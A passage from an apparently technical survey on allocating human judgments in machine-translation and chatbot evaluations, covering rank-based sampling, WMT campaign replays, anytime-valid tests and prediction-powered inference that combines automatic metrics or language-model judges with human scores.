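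This makes the ranking of the weakest systems less reliable. The standard error of the gap between the last two rises from 2.8 points to 5.1, so their order becomes close to a guess unless they are far apart.

### Why the square root of importance

Zouhar and colleagues derive 1/rank from how much each system matters. They give the leader an importance of 1, the runner-up 1/4, the third system 1/9 and so on. They show that, under certain assumptions, the number of judgments each system receives should be proportional to the square root of its importance, which here is 1/rank.

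The proof minimises the sum of the variances of the systems' averages, each weighted by the system's importance. The average of n judgments has variance σ²/n, and one more judgment reduces it by about σ²/n². In the best allocation, one more judgment must lower the weighted sum equally for every system, because otherwise moving a judgment from one system to another would lower it further. Importance divided by n² is therefore the same for all systems, so n is proportional to the square root of importance.

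For example, suppose one system has an importance of 4, another has an importance of 1, and there are 300 judgments to divide. Splitting them 150 to 150 gives a weighted sum of 0.033σ², and so does splitting them 240 to 60, in proportion to importance. Splitting them 200 to 100, in proportion to the square root of importance, gives 0.030σ². If all systems are equally important, the square-root rule gives them equal shares.

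The result depends on several assumptions. It minimises variance as a proxy for ranking errors, which also depend on how far apart the systems are. It assumes that all systems' scores are equally noisy, but in WMT data the better systems' scores vary slightly less. It also treats the errors in different systems' averages as independent, although the shared queue makes them dependent.

The shared queue makes rank-based sampling less helpful for comparing the top two systems. If two systems' scores on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, rank-based sampling reduces the variance of the gap between the top two to 44% of its value under equal shares, instead of 33%, because the runner-up has no scores on half of the leader's items. Dividing the same 678 judgments equally between the two would reduce the variance to about 30%. In practice, closely matched systems often swap ranks during a campaign,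 which makes their shares more equal.

### Confusion minimisation

Rank-based sampling also ignores the gaps between systems. A leader that is 10 points ahead of everyone still receives 30% of the judgments, although nobody doubts that it is first. *Confusion minimisation*, the other main rule in the study, sends judgments where they are most likely to settle the order:

1. For each pair of systems, the program divides the gap between their current averages by its standard error and converts the result into a probability that their current order is right.
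2. It recalculates this probability as if one system had received one more judgment and its average had stayed the same. The standard error is then slightly smaller, so the probability is slightly higher.
3. It multiplies each increase by the importance of both systems and adds up the increases over all the pairs that include the system.
4. It chooses the system with the largest total.

Suppose systems A, B and C average 92, 91 and 85, each after 100 judgments with a standard deviation of 20. The probability that A and B are in the right order is 64%, and for A and C it is 99%. One more judgment of A has the largest weighted benefit. The benefit is slightly smaller for B, and for C it is a fifth of A's. A system that joins late has a large standard error because it has few judgments, so the rule usually judges it often until it catches up.

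The rule works poorly when two systems have almost equal average scores. It assumes the averages won't change, so it predicts that more judgments will do little to settle the systems' order. The predicted benefit is greatest when the gap is one standard error, and only about a sixth as large when the gap is a tenth of a standard error. New scores usually widen such a small gap, but the rule may not select these systems for a while.

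### Replaying 37 WMT campaigns

Zouhar and colleagues tested the rules on 37 WMT evaluations from 2023 to 2025, averaging 15 systems and 570 items. The human scores, about 290,000 of them, already existed, so a program could reveal them one at a time following each rule. The researchers repeated this 100 times at a range of budgets and compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from all the data.

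They measured the match with a weighted rank correlation, which weights each pair of systems by the product of their importances. With fifteen systems, swapping the top two lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.29, while swapping the last two leaves it above 0.9999.

Equal allocation averaged 0.924, rank-based sampling 0.951 and confusion minimisation 0.950, so confusion minimisation did no better than rank-based sampling despite being more complicated. If swapping the top two systems were the only possible error, these averages would mean that the swap happened in 11% of runs with equal allocation and in 7% with either of the other rules.

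For comparison, the researchers tried a program that had access to all the scores and always picked the system whose next score would improve the ranking most. It also reached 0.951, which suggests that a cleverer rule wouldn't gain much on this measure. That figure isn't a strict upper limit, though, because the program looks only one step ahead.

The gains depend mostly on the choice of measure. When all pairs counted equally, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.892 with equal allocation to 0.885 with rank-based sampling. When the lowest-ranked systems counted most, it fell from 0.920 to 0.897. The average p-value between neighbours in the ranking fell only from 0.472 to 0.453. That average includes the weak systems, whose comparisons became noisier, but such a small drop is no reason to expect many more significant differences overall.

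Dynamic allocation should help more when there are more systems that can be judged less often. In artificial data with 50 systems, rank-based sampling raised the weighted correlation by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how the researchers generated the scores.

The simulation treats the full-data ranking as true, but that ranking is also noisy and contains the same scores that the rules sampled. No system could receive more judgments than the original campaign had collected for it, so the leading systems sometimes ran out of items. An organiser with a large supply of new texts might gain more from the rules.

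### Hard items first

Organisers can combine dynamic allocation with item selection by having annotators judge the most informative items first. Zouhar and colleagues tried ordering items by difficulty, estimated from an automatic metric's scores, and by difficulty divided by estimated annotation time. The table shows the weighted correlations.

| Order of items | Equal allocation | Rank-based, simple averages | Rank-based, corrected averages |
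|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
| Easy first | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
| Hard first | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Hard first, adjusted for time | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

The last column uses a correction that is needed when the queue isn't in random order. Suppose systems A and B are equally good and would both average 70 on the 100 hardest items and 90 on the next 100. If A has been judged on all 200 items and B only on the first 100, A averages 80 and B averages 70. A's lead of 10 points comes entirely from the order of the queue. The program then ranks B lower and gives it fewer judgments, which keeps B on the hard items for longer and prolongs the error. If the easy items come first, the error instead favours systems with few judgments.

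The correction assumes that each score is the sum of the system's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise. A program finds the values that best fit the existing scores, predicts the missing scores, and then averages each system's scores over all the items. In the example, A's scores show that the second hundred items are 20 points easier, so the program predicts that B would average 90 on them. This brings B's overall average to 80.

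This works only if easier items raise every system's score by the same amount, and near the top of the scale they often don't. A strong system that scores 85 on hard items and 98 on easy ones gains 13 points. A weak system that scores 60 on the hard items might gain 30, but the program would predict a gain of only 13 and underrate it. That does little harm if the weak system is far behind.

Most of the benefit from ordering the items came from accounting for annotation time. Under equal allocation, putting hard items first raised the correlation only from 0.924 to 0.928, while adjusting for time raised it to 0.942. Rank-based sampling with the correction added another 0.020.

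### Earlier adaptive methods

Zouhar and colleagues trace this kind of problem to the statistician Bechhofer, who in 1954 looked for the smallest sample needed to select, with a stated probability, a candidate within a chosen margin of the true best. Research on computer simulations later showed that candidates should get more samples if their results are noisy or close to the leader's.

Evaluators of language technology have often used adaptive methods to choose which systems to compare. Rating systems such as TrueSkill, which matches players in video games, predict who will win and can pick opponents whose match would be close, which makes the result more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information that a decisive vote gives about the rating gap is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the stronger system's win rate. This product is 0.25 in an even match but only 0.08 when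 one system leads by 400 points and wins 91% of the time. One vote between equals gives about as much information as three votes on such a mismatch.

Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme applied this principle to translation evaluation in 2014, and Chiang and colleagues later used it on Chatbot Arena. Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) treated the choice of pairs as a *duelling bandit* problem, in which each trial compares two options. Their approach uses an *upper confidence bound*, the highest value that a system's true quality could plausibly have. A system with few votes has a high bound because its quality is still uncertain, so the program keeps testing it until its bound drops below those of its rivals.

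Pairwise methods of this kind usually try to estimate the whole ranking. A translation campaign that scores systems one at a time can more easily collect fewer judgments of the weak systems, because each score involves only one system.

In the 37-campaign simulation, an upper-confidence-bound rule for single scores averaged 0.943, better than equal allocation but below rank-based sampling. Dropping the weaker half of the systems after each round averaged 0.937. Early elimination saves judgments, but it can permanently remove a good system whose first scores were low by chance. Rank-based sampling keeps judging every system, and even the one in fifteenth place receives about 2% of new judgments.

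### Dynamic allocation at WMT 2026

Zouhar and colleagues confirm that WMT used dynamic sampling in its 2026 campaign. Zouhar, Kocmi and Bojar, who worked on the allocation study, also help organise the campaign. WMT's advance plan was for people to judge every submitted system except broken outliers, whereas in 2025 WMT first narrowed the field with automatic metrics. Dynamic sampling makes it practical for people to decide which systems are weak, because a weak system in the example above needs about 30 judgments instead of 100.

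*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the data that WMT released, which covers 23 language pairs and 48 systems. The annotators used contrastive ESA, with several translations on one screen. Not counting tutorials and attention checks, the data contains 102,060 annotation items (an average of about 4,400 per language pair) and 561,481 marked errors from 383 annotators. About 19% of the translated segments had more than one annotation.

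Kanojia and colleagues entered PseudoRef, a system that used automatic metrics to choose among 26 machine translations of each document. Annotators judged PseudoRef on all 691 segments in five language pairs, including Japanese and Armenian, but on only 70 in Simplified Chinese and 167 in Korean.

Dynamic sampling would produce such differences if PseudoRef did badly in the languages where it received few judgments. In Simplified Chinese and Korean, it scored about 11 points below the average of six strong systems on the same segments. It was only 1 point behind in Armenian, where annotators judged every segment, but 9.5 points behind in Japanese, which also had full coverage. The amount of annotation available in each language probably mattered too.

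Systems' average scores are hard to compare when annotators judge them on different segments. PseudoRef averaged 78.0 on the segments it shared with human translations made from scratch, but 74.7 on those it shared with edited machine translations. The system was the same, so the 3-point difference comes from the segments. Kanojia and colleagues therefore compare two systems only on texts where annotators judged both.

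The averaging method mattered even more. Over sixteen language pairs, PseudoRef ranked thirteenth of 44 systems when every segment counted equally, but twentieth when every document did. The same change moved edited machine translations from eighth to second. Each speech transcript was a single segment, while a software document had up to 37, so speech made up 20% of PseudoRef's segments but 66% of its documents. Translations from scratch ranked first under both methods, although the automatic scorer FACET had ranked them far lower.

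### Why ordinary significance tests fail

An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of judgments doesn't depend on the results. Dynamic allocation violates this assumption and also biases the averages.

Collecting more judgments only for systems that score well early on biases the averages downward, because scores that start too low are never corrected. Take a system whose true average is 80. After 25 judgments with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 4 points, so its measured average could easily be 84 or 76. If it is 84, the program collects another 75 judgments, which average 80 and bring the overall average down to 81. If it is 76, the program stops judging the system and the average stays at 76. The mean of these two equally likely outcomes is 78.5, which is 1.5 points below the true average. Rank-based sampling weakens this bias because low-ranked systems keep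 receiving some judgments.

Zouhar and colleagues tested a rule that selects systems with wide confidence intervals or with high p-values against their neighbours. It produced the lowest average p-value of any method in their comparison, 0.412, but its weighted correlation was 0.869, well below that of equal allocation. When a comparison reached a low p-value by chance, the rule stopped assigning judgments to it, so the error could not be corrected.

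Stopping when the results look good creates false positives in a similar way. If two systems are equal and organisers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is 14%. With ten batches it is 19%. If they test after every judgment and keep collecting judgments indefinitely, they will eventually get a significant result. The interim tests that Wei and colleagues simulated prevent this for a few planned stops, but they don't account for using earlier results to choose which systems to judge next.

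### Intervals that hold at any time

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-positive rate no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such tests mainly to measure how many rigged votes a leaderboard can withstand, but the method also works for honest votes.

The test can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and, at every vote between systems A and B, bets a fixed share of their current wealth on A. If the share is a tenth, for example, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.1, each loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B, these bets are at best fair, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it does reach 20, the organisers can declare A better with a false-positive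 rate of at most 5%, whatever their reason for stopping.

The bets stay fair even if the platform uses all earlier results to choose which pair to show next. The choice affects which pairs people vote on, but it doesn't make an equal opponent more likely to lose. For 0–100 scores, the same approach is easiest when both translations are on one screen, because the two scores are then collected together.

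This protection requires more votes. If A wins 60 of 100 votes, an ordinary test gives a p-value of 4.6%, but the gambler has only 4.5 units. At the same win rate, the wealth doesn't reach 20 until about 200 votes. A larger bet that multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8 would reach 20 in about 150. But if A's true win rate were 55%, wealth wouldn't grow with the larger bet, while the smaller one would reach 20 after about 600 votes. Nobody knows the right size in advance, so Khosravi and Huo run fourteen bets of different sizes at once and average their wealth.

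Close pairs often remain undecided. When Khosravi and Huo tested all pairs together using 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the method didn't confirm that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also didn't confirm the order of the top two models on any of five automatically scored benchmarks.

Anytime-valid intervals also exist for average scores. They are valid at every sample size at once, so they stay valid however many judgments the allocation rule gives a system. One common kind extends at least 3.0 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it needs about 2.4 times as many judgments to reach the same width. In the fifteen-system example, this cancels most of the benefit of rank-based sampling. The sampling cuts the variance of the top gap to a third, but the anytime-valid interval for that gap is only about 11% narrower than an ordinary interval under equal allocation.

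A cheaper solution is to use separate judgments for choosing the finalists and comparing them. Organisers could give fifteen systems 33 judgments each, pick two finalists, and use the remaining 1,000 or so judgments to compare them on new items. An ordinary test is valid because the number of new judgments is fixed and none of them influenced the choice of finalists. With independent scores and a standard deviation of 20 points, the test would reliably detect a gap of 3.5 points. However, the best system may not reach the final. After 33 judgments each, a system still has a 34% chance of scoring below a rival that is actually 2 points worse.

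### When weak systems disappear

Under dynamic allocation, annotators judge fewer bad translations as a campaign goes on, and they may become stricter about the good ones. Zouhar and colleagues name this as a practical risk of most of their methods.

The risk is greatest when the program eliminates systems. Suppose A deserves 90 and B deserves 88, and the program drops B halfway through. If annotators then become 5 points stricter, A scores 90 in the first half and 85 in the second, for an average of 87.5. B keeps its 88 and finishes ahead. If annotators judge both systems throughout the campaign, the change lowers both averages about equally. Rank-based sampling has nearly the same effect as long as the ranking is stable, but a system that climbs late receives most of its judgments after annotators have become stricter.

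Showing the systems side by side partly solves the problem, because a stricter annotator is likely to mark down everything on the screen. But in the experiment with *Contrastive ESA*, a translation scored about half a point lower beside stronger ones, and rank-based sampling shows translations beside strong ones more often. Arena visitors' standards also rose, even though they see answers side by side.

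Some changes in annotators' standards could help. Annotators who see only good translations might start using more of the scale to distinguish them, which would widen the gaps between the leading systems. But the later scores would then no longer be comparable with the earlier ones.

As on Arena, unchanged outputs can reveal the drift. Annotators could rescore some early outputs near the end, without knowing which ones are repeats, and the organisers could then add the date of each judgment to the model that already corrects for item difficulty. The 37-campaign simulation can't show how large the drift would be, because the original annotators saw weak systems as often as strong ones. WMT could measure it by assigning some annotators to equal allocation and others to dynamic allocation, then comparing their scores for the same translations.

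## Combining a few human judgments with many automatic scores

Dynamic allocation changes which systems people judge, but the ranking still depends on human scores alone. Automatic metrics could add far more data. Judging two systems on 10,000 paragraphs would take annotators 200 hours at 36 seconds per judgment, while a metric can score the same outputs at almost no cost. But metrics are biased, so organisers need a way to use their scores without biasing the ranking.

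### Narrow intervals around a wrong answer

Scoring more items reduces a metric's random error but not its bias. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but a metric scores A 1 point higher on average because of A's style. If the difference between their scores on a paragraph has a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% confidence interval from 100 paragraphs has an 83% chance of containing the true gap of zero. With 1,000 paragraphs the chance falls to 11%, and with 10,000 it is almost nil, because the interval narrows around a gap of 1 point instead of zero.

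Gao and colleagues used WMT data to test 95% intervals calculated from metric scores alone. They treated the human scores of a whole dataset as the truth and drew random samples of segments. With GEMBA, the language-model metric, the intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time.

MetricX, a metric trained on human scores, also showed bias. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, a test using MetricX scores for 880 segments detected some gaps between systems less often than a test using human scores for 80 segments. An unbiased metric with eleven times as many scores should have detected them more often.

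A biased judge can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes-or-no questions when a language model's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. System A gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and B gets the same 80 right plus 5 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, a system matches the judge only by being wrong too. A therefore matches the judge on 90 questions and B on 95, so B appears better.

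High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate or underrate a system by up to 15 percentage points. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

Evaluators could try to correct each known cause of bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language-model judges and found that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while bias from answer order was at most 0.04. Swapping the order of the answers, a common precaution, would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

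Correcting a judge for a specific bias can also make it less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge for favouring long summaries, on a dataset where people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The judge became worse at finding the best summaries, and its score fell from 0.52 to 0.43. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, report that telling judges to ignore features such as citation formatting can reduce bias but also make them less able to detect real differences in quality.

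### Measuring the bias on a few items

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) measures the bias in the automatic scores on items that people have judged, then subtracts it. This works even if no one knows what causes the bias. The name comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), but statisticians have long used the same idea, called *control variates*, to make simulations more precise.

Suppose A and B have translated L items that people judged and U further items that only the metric scored. For each item, the human difference is A's human score minus B's, and the metric difference is A's metric score minus B's. The estimate has two parts:

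estimated gap = λ × (average metric difference on the U items) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the L items

The first part of the estimate is the metric's estimate of the gap, multiplied by a weight λ. The second part is a correction, the average human difference minus λ times the average metric difference on the judged items. If the metric gives A 5 points too many on every item, the first part rises by 5λ and the second falls by 5λ, so the bias cancels. The bias can also vary between items, as long as the judged items are a random sample of all the items.

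For example, suppose people judge 200 paragraphs and give A an average lead of 3 points. The metric gives A a lead of 2 points on those paragraphs but only 1 point on 800 others, so the judged paragraphs probably favoured A by chance. With a weight of 0.96 on the metric, A's estimated lead is 0.96 × 1 + (3 − 0.96 × 2), or 2.04 points.

### The best weight

The weight determines how much the metric reduces or adds to the noise. The variance of the estimate is:

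variance = Var(H)/L − 2λ × Cov(H, M)/L + λ² × Var(M) × (1/L + 1/U)

Here H is the human difference and M is the metric difference. The middle term is the benefit of a metric that rises and falls with human scores, and the last is the metric's own noise. The variance is lowest when:

λ = Cov(H, M) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(M))

Substituting this weight gives a simpler formula:

variance = Var(H)/L × (1 − ρ² × U/(L + U))

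Here ρ is the correlation between the human and metric differences. Without a metric, the variance is Var(H)/L. Using the metric reduces it by a fraction ρ² × U/(L + U), which is close to ρ² when U is much larger than L.

In the example, suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the human differences and 10 points for the metric differences, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The best weight is then 0.96, the value used above. The variance falls by 0.36 × 0.8, or 29%, the same reduction as having people judge 281 paragraphs instead of 200. The standard error falls from 1.41 to 1.19 points, and the smallest reliably detectable gap falls from 4.0 to 3.3 points.

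A more precise estimate isn't always more significant. A's original lead of 3 points was 2.1 standard errors from zero, so it was significant. The corrected lead of 2.04 points is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, because part of the original lead came from the choice of paragraphs.

A fixed weight of 1 also gives an unbiased estimate, but it can be less precise than one based on human judgments alone. If the human and metric differences have the same standard deviation and a correlation of only 0.2, a weight of 1 raises the variance by at least 60%. The best weight for a metric uncorrelated with human scores is zero, which leaves the human estimate unchanged. A metric that tends to move in the opposite direction from human scores gets a negative weight and still makes the estimate more precise.

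### Savings on six translation datasets

Gao and colleagues call the average of ρ² over all pairs of systems the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. It estimates the share of human judgments that a metric can replace without losing precision when many more items have automatic scores than human judgments. The table compares the best metric for each dataset with BLEU, which counts matching words.

| Dataset | Best metric | Saving with best metric | Saving with BLEU |
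|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics therefore save less than a fifth of the judgments. Wei and colleagues' results for Microsoft's campaigns imply a similar saving of about 17%.

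The savings are small because metrics track the difference between two translations less well than the quality of one. On Czech-to-Ukrainian, the average correlation with human judgments was 0.43 for single scores but only 0.25 for differences. Hard paragraphs lower both systems' scores, so a metric that detects them correlates better with the human scores for a single system. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes most of that effect. Even so, scoring both systems on the same paragraphs was nearly always more precise than scoring them on different ones.

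A metric can also rank systems well without saving many judgments. On Japanese-to-English, XLsim's average system scores correlated at 0.987 with the human averages, the highest of 35 metrics. It ranked only nineteenth for savings, at 5.6%, because PPI depends on how well a metric tracks differences on individual items.

Intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone usually missed the true gap between systems. Combining those scores with human scores still reduced the number of human judgments needed by 6% to 9% on the three datasets that included a version of GEMBA. The combined intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

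Gao and colleagues also measured power directly. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 with only MetricX scores, then counted how often each test detected the difference between two systems. The combined test consistently had slightly more power than the human-only test, as expected from a small saving. For example, a 12% saving would raise power from 80% with human scores alone to only about 85%.

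### False positives in small samples

The variance formula assumes that the organisers know the best weight, but they have to estimate it from the same few items that people judged. The weight then partly fits the noise in those items, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

Gao and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the two systems were equally good. With 20 human-scored items, 800 others and a correlation of 0.7, a standard z-test at the 5% level gave false positives 10.4% of the time. When extreme differences were more common, the rate rose to 12.3%. With a correlation of 0.3, the two rates were 7.2% and 8.8%. The same kind of test on human scores alone never exceeded 5.9%. In very small samples, some of the combined test's extra power may therefore come from these additional false positives.

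A *permutation test* avoids most of the problem by repeating the whole calculation on shuffled data:

1. The program subtracts the metric's overall average difference from each metric difference, so that the metric's bias doesn't affect the test.
2. For each item, it flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of both the human and the metric difference.
3. It recalculates the weight and the estimated gap.
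4. It repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled estimates at least as large as the real one.

This kept the false-positive rate between 4.8% and 5.1% with 20 human-scored items. It has somewhat less power than the z-test, especially in small samples. It also assumes that if the systems are equal on average, a lead of any given size is as likely for A as for B. This would not be true if A were usually slightly better but occasionally failed badly.

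### Annotator noise limits the saving

A metric can predict the quality of a translation, but not the noise in an annotator's score. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, separated the two kinds of variance. For the average score of one system on n items, with one judgment each and many more items scored by the metric, they derive:

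variance = (quality variance × (1 − r²) + noise variance) / n

Here r is the correlation between the metric and the average score an output would get from infinitely many annotators. Even a perfect metric, with r = 1, removes only the first term. Chaganty and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method using the same metric can do better in the worst case.

In tests on summaries and answers to questions, the method reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. The savings were small because the metrics of the time were weak and the annotators' judgments were very noisy. For overall summary quality, the variance from annotator noise equaled the variance in quality itself, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half the judgments.

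Asking annotators to correct a summary instead of rating it made the noise in their judgments much smaller relative to real differences in quality. With that task, a perfect automatic metric could have reduced the number of judgments needed by almost three-quarters. But a corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

Metrics have improved since 2018, but the best savings on the WMT datasets have stayed similar. One reason is that WMT's human scores are noisy too. In Wei and Jia's 2019 data, even a perfect metric could have saved at most 45% of the judgments needed to estimate one system's average.

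### Savings on the closest systems

Savings matter most when comparing nearly equal systems, which takes thousands of judgments. A 12% reduction saves about 380 items when a comparison requires 3,140, but only about 24 when it requires 196.

The percentage saved will probably be lower for nearly equal systems because of annotator noise, at least when their translations are similar. With the 2019 variances, a perfect metric could save at most 29% of the judgments if the two systems' true scores had a correlation of 0.5, and at most 8% if the correlation were 0.9. The limit may be higher if the same annotator judges both systems, because some of that person's noise then cancels out.

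How much an automatic metric helps depends more on how similar the two systems' translations are than on how close their average scores are. Two systems from different companies can have the same average but make different mistakes, so their human scores differ on individual translations in ways the metric may predict. Two versions of one system may make nearly all the same mistakes, so most of the variation in their score differences is annotator noise, which the metric can't predict.

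Metrics may also be worse at comparing good outputs. Chaganty and colleagues studied ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with a reference answer. Of the 1,455 distinct answers in their data, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5. Wrong answers usually scored low too, so the metric was better at identifying bad answers than good ones. Modern metrics depend less on exact wording, so this is only weak evidence about them.

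Gao and colleagues average the savings over all pairs in a dataset, so their results don't show how much is saved on close pairs. When they counted the annotations each metric saved in repeated samples, the totals closely followed the saving ratio. But they left out every pair for which human scores alone could not reach 80% power, and those are mostly the closest pairs. The published savings of 9% to 19% therefore can't be assumed to hold at the top of a ranking. Organisers could check this with existing data by sorting the pairs by gap and calculating ρ² for each one.

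### Judges no better than the systems they judge

Better automatic judges may not bring larger savings, because the systems they judge are improving too. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for tasks where each output is either right or wrong. If the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is, then ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method can save more than half of the human labels, however many outputs the judge scores.

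Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. The judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so it agrees with the true verdicts 90% of the time. Half of its rejections are mistaken, so they don't reliably show where the system fails. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is 0.44, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 44%.

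Agreement alone is a poor guide to how much human annotation a judge saves. A judge that approved a random 90% of this system's answers would agree with the true verdicts 82% of the time and have no bias, but it would not reduce the number of human judgments needed.

In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the possible saving in labels exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts raised the possible saving to slightly over half for Llama 3 70B too, but not for systems closer to the judge's level. Dorner and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of PPI, in which the method rarely helped more than 50% extra labels would have, equivalent to needing a third fewer labels.

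The theorem is poorly suited to ranking close systems. It applies to the score of one system, not to the gap between two, and it requires right-or-wrong human verdicts, not scores from 0 to 100. Dorner and colleagues include arena votes by counting a win as "right". But if a system wins 51% of votes against a close rival, the theorem applies only when the judge agrees with voters between 50% and 51% of the time, and any useful judge would agree more often.

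The limit can also be higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, using it could save up to three-quarters of the labels. For translation, though, Gao and colleagues measured savings far below one half, so annotator noise and weak correlations matter more than this theorem.

### Combining judges with pairwise votes

PPI works for votes much as it does for scores. A language model judge picks the better answer on many prompts, and people vote on some of the same prompts. Evaluators then correct the judge's overall win rate using the difference between the human and judge win rates on the shared prompts. Other researchers have extended the method to Bradley–Terry ratings.

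When two systems are nearly equal, the reduction in human votes follows from how often the judge agrees with voters. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, the correlation between its choices and the votes is 2 × agreement rate − 1. The table applies this to the 9,480 decisive votes needed to detect a gap of 10 rating points with 80% power. The calculation assumes unlimited automatic judgments and ignores ties.

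| Agreement with voters | Share of votes saved | Human votes still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 9,100 |
| 70% | 16% | 7,960 |
| 80% | 36% | 6,070 |
| 85% | 49% | 4,830 |
| 90% | 64% | 3,410 |

Saving about half of the human judgments is plausible only if the automatic judge agrees with people very often. Dorner and colleagues cite 85% agreement between language-model judges and experts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. That figure covers six chatbots of varying quality, and agreement is probably lower for two close ones, because even people disagree about which is better. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's choices to calculate the possible saving for each chatbot, it came close to one half in some cases but never exceeded it.

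An arena would also have to run both systems on thousands of extra prompts from the same mix of users so that the judge could compare their responses.

### Planning the number of human judgments

Organisers can take the metric into account when they plan an evaluation. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the number of human-scored items needed when the number of items with only automatic scores is fixed. If n₀ is the number needed without a metric and N is the number of items with only automatic scores, their formula becomes:

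n = ½ × (n₀ − N + √((n₀ − N)² + 4 × N × n₀ × (1 − ρ²)))

The table uses it for a 2-point gap at 5% significance and 80% power, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Human scores alone would require 785 items. A correlation of 0.35, typical of the best metrics on the WMT datasets, saves about 12%.

| Items with only automatic scores | Human-scored items, correlation 0.35 | Human-scored items, correlation 0.6 |
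|---|---|---|
| 800 | 735 | 627 |
| 3,200 | 707 | 544 |
| 10,000 | 696 | 517 |
| Unlimited | 689 | 503 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand extra items. With unlimited extra items, the formula reduces to n₀ × (1 − ρ²), which Chen, Guo and Li recommend as a rule of thumb.

The savings should be estimated from the correlation between human and automatic score differences, which can be quite unlike the correlation for single scores. For Czech-to-Ukrainian, the average single-score correlation of 0.43 implies saving 18% of the judgments, but the average correlation for differences is 0.25, which implies saving only 6%.

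A small pilot also estimates the saving poorly. If the correlation is 0.35 on 100 items, the true value could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.51, which means a saving of 3% to 26%. Data from an earlier campaign with the same protocol is usually a better guide, though the correlation may change when new systems enter or developers start training on the metric.

Existing test sets may be too small to give the full saving. In WMT's 2025 Czech-to-Ukrainian evaluation, people judged about half of the 452 segments. With equal numbers of judged and unjudged segments, a metric that could save 12% with unlimited unjudged segments would save only 6%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, as assumed earlier, the smallest reliably detectable gap would fall from 1.9 to 1.8 points. Unlimited extra segments would lower it only to 1.7, still about twice Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4.1.

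That calculation also assumes that WMT chose the judged half at random, but WMT chose the segments on which the translations differed most. The metric's bias may be different on those segments, so subtracting that bias from the results on the other segments could introduce a new error. Organisers who want to combine PPI with item selection therefore have to reweight the results.

Dynamic allocation causes a similar difficulty, because the number of judgments depends on earlier scores. It also leaves weak systems with perhaps 30 judgments each, close to the sample size at which the z-test produced too many false positives.

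Annotators must also score independently of the metric. If they see its error marks while scoring, their scores may correlate more strongly with the metric's and the saving may look larger, but the correction can no longer remove any bias they pick up from the marks.
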